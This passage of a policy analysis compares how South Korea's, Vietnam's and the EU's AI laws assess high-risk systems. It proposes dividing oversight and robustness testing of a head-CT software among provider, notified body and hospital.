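South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the term "high-impact AI" for the riskiest systems. The areas it lists include medical devices, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The company decides before deployment whether its product is high-impact and may ask the science ministry to assess this, according to the law firm Cooley (*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

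The Act does not require anyone outside the company to test the product. *Korea's New AI Law*, from the think tank ECIPE, says companies should "endeavour" to obtain inspection and certification in advance. It says users should give priority to certified systems, but the Act does not explicitly require users to choose one. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English list of the Act's articles (2026) puts certification under the heading "Support". The head-CT software would still need approval under Korea's separate medical device rules.

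The Act requires companies to ensure that people manage and supervise high-impact AI, and to keep documents that show their safety measures, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). The Act doesn't specify a test or pass mark for oversight. The Ministry of Science and ICT also planned a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so for now companies have little reason to go beyond the minimum.

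Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, looks more like the EU's. It requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into service, according to the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A registered or recognised outside organisation must assess the systems on a special list. For other high-risk systems, the provider may assess itself or hire such an organisation.

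In June 2026 Vietnam's government listed 46 high-risk systems, which LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces. Only six need outside certification. Four of these make automatic decisions about benefits or budgets under ethnic policies, or classify people by ethnicity or religion. The other two are a robot that treats patients without a professional confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification for certain court cases. As far as this law is concerned, providers may assess the rest themselves, including AI that steers aircraft away from collisions.

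Many entries on Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems apply only if no human reviews the output. A system that decides on loans, for example, is high-risk only if it acts without independent approval by a credit officer. A bank could therefore get its system off the list by having an officer approve each loan in five seconds, without anyone testing whether the officer catches mistakes. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, in *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), describes the condition for exemption as "meaningful" human review, but the entry on loans does not define or measure it. In the EU, by contrast, a hiring tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

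The head-CT software is not on Vietnam's list, because the only healthcare entries are surgical and treatment robots. Companies must design listed products for human oversight and intervention, but the law does not explain how to test this. A February draft of the implementing decree called for technical testing and an examination of documents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning performance monitoring requirements in Decree No. 2026/ND-CP* (2026). The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins noted that guidance on assessment methods was still pending after the government adopted the decree (*Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree*, 2026). Another law firm, VCI Legal, found it unclear which organisations were licensed to do the assessments and advised providers to be careful (*Vietnam's New AI Decree 142*, 2026).

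Two parts of Vietnam's law are worth copying. It lets authorities use sandbox results as a basis for recognising conformity, which would answer one of Ahern's objections to the European sandbox. It also promises start-ups and smaller companies help with the cost of conformity assessment.

### Splitting the work

None of these organisations can do all the testing well. The provider knows the product and can pay for a trial, but wants the trial to succeed. The notified body is more independent but has few psychologists. The hospital can test the product in a real workplace but is the last to be involved. It therefore makes sense to divide the work among them, in different ways for human oversight and robustness.

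| Task | Human oversight | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and pass mark | The provider writes the plan and the notified body approves it | The notified body uses one plan for all similar products |
| Main test | The provider runs it, preferably in a specialist laboratory | The notified body or a laboratory runs it on secret scans |
| Check | The notified body watches sessions and repeats a sample | A second laboratory reruns the test |
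| Confirmation on site | The hospital tests its own radiologists | The hospital runs the software silently on its recent scans |

Drug regulators have worked in roughly this way for decades. The company pays for and runs the trial after a regulator and an ethics committee approve the plan, and inspectors visit some of the sites. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed borrowing from this system for general-purpose AI models. Developers would have to prove safety at set points, and regulators would examine the evidence with help from independent evaluators. Green's proposal for government algorithms would also require the agency that wants to use one to prove that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* calls for a workable combination of checklists and experiments, but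 leaves open who should do which.

For the head-CT software, the company would first write the plan for its trial with 20 radiologists. It would give the notified body 100 mistakes the software had made, and the body would draw the 20 seeded errors from them at random so that the company could not pick easy ones. The body can approve or reject the plan with reasons but must not write it, because EU rules forbid the body to act as the company's consultant. If the software is in class III, the company can also ask a public panel of medical experts about its plan for clinical evidence. The panel's opinion is not binding, but it would be useful for setting the pass mark.

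The company then runs the trial. Recording every session and letting the notified body choose afterwards which ones to watch would be better than putting an inspector in the room, who would discourage coaching only while present. Suppose each radiologist attends two half-day sessions, making 40 sessions in all, and someone gives hints in ten of them. If the body watches four sessions at random, it has a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If it watches eight, the chance is 92%.

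Next, the notified body repeats the trial with five radiologists it recruits itself. At the fees assumed earlier, this costs €7,500 on top of the original €30,000. The notified body might investigate if its radiologists' catch rate is more than 15 percentage points below the company's. If the company claimed 80% and the true rate is 50%, the repeat would lead to an investigation about 95% of the time. If the true rate is 72%, it would do so less than one time in five. An honest company would face a needless investigation about once in 40 trials. The notified body would have to find smaller discrepancies by checking the recordings and raw data.

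Finally, each hospital tests its own radiologists before the software goes live. With twelve radiologists and 100 scans each, this takes about 60 hours of their time. If the certified catch rate is at least 70% and they catch 55%, the hospital should delay the launch and tell the company, which must pass the result on to the notified body. The AI Act does not require this test, but the company could make it compulsory by including it in the instructions, which the hospital has to follow. A notified body could require the company to include it before issuing the certificate.

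### What critics say

One objection is that the company still runs the most important test. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued for auditors who have no contract with the company they examine and a legal right to the access they need. The history of car approval supports their argument. European rules let carmakers run some approval tests in their own facilities while a technical service supervises. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide before road measurements led to its exposure in 2015.

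The EU responded by requiring more repeat tests. Each member state must now check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the previous year. Authorities could easily meet a similar quota for AI robustness, since they can get the software from a hospital and rerun the tests. For oversight, they could collect the results of tests run by the hospitals rather than the company.

Dividing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible. If the product misses a bleed, the provider could point to the approved plan, the notified body to the hospital's test, and the hospital to the certificate. Boeing and the FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX. Each step should therefore have one named organisation that answers for it, and the provider should remain responsible for the whole product, as it already is when it signs the declaration of conformity.

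The cost is a more serious problem for small companies. The 2026 regulation lets them use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The Commission still has to design the form, and if it has no place for the results of a trial with users, small companies may conclude that they don't need one. It would be better to pay part of the cost of the trial, as Vietnam plans to do for conformity assessments.

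The split also leaves a gap for hiring tools, where the evidence on oversight is weakest. These tools go through internal control, so no notified body approves the plan, watches the recordings or repeats the trial. The employer could still test its own recruiters with deliberately lowered scores, but it would be checking a claim about oversight that nobody outside the provider had examined.
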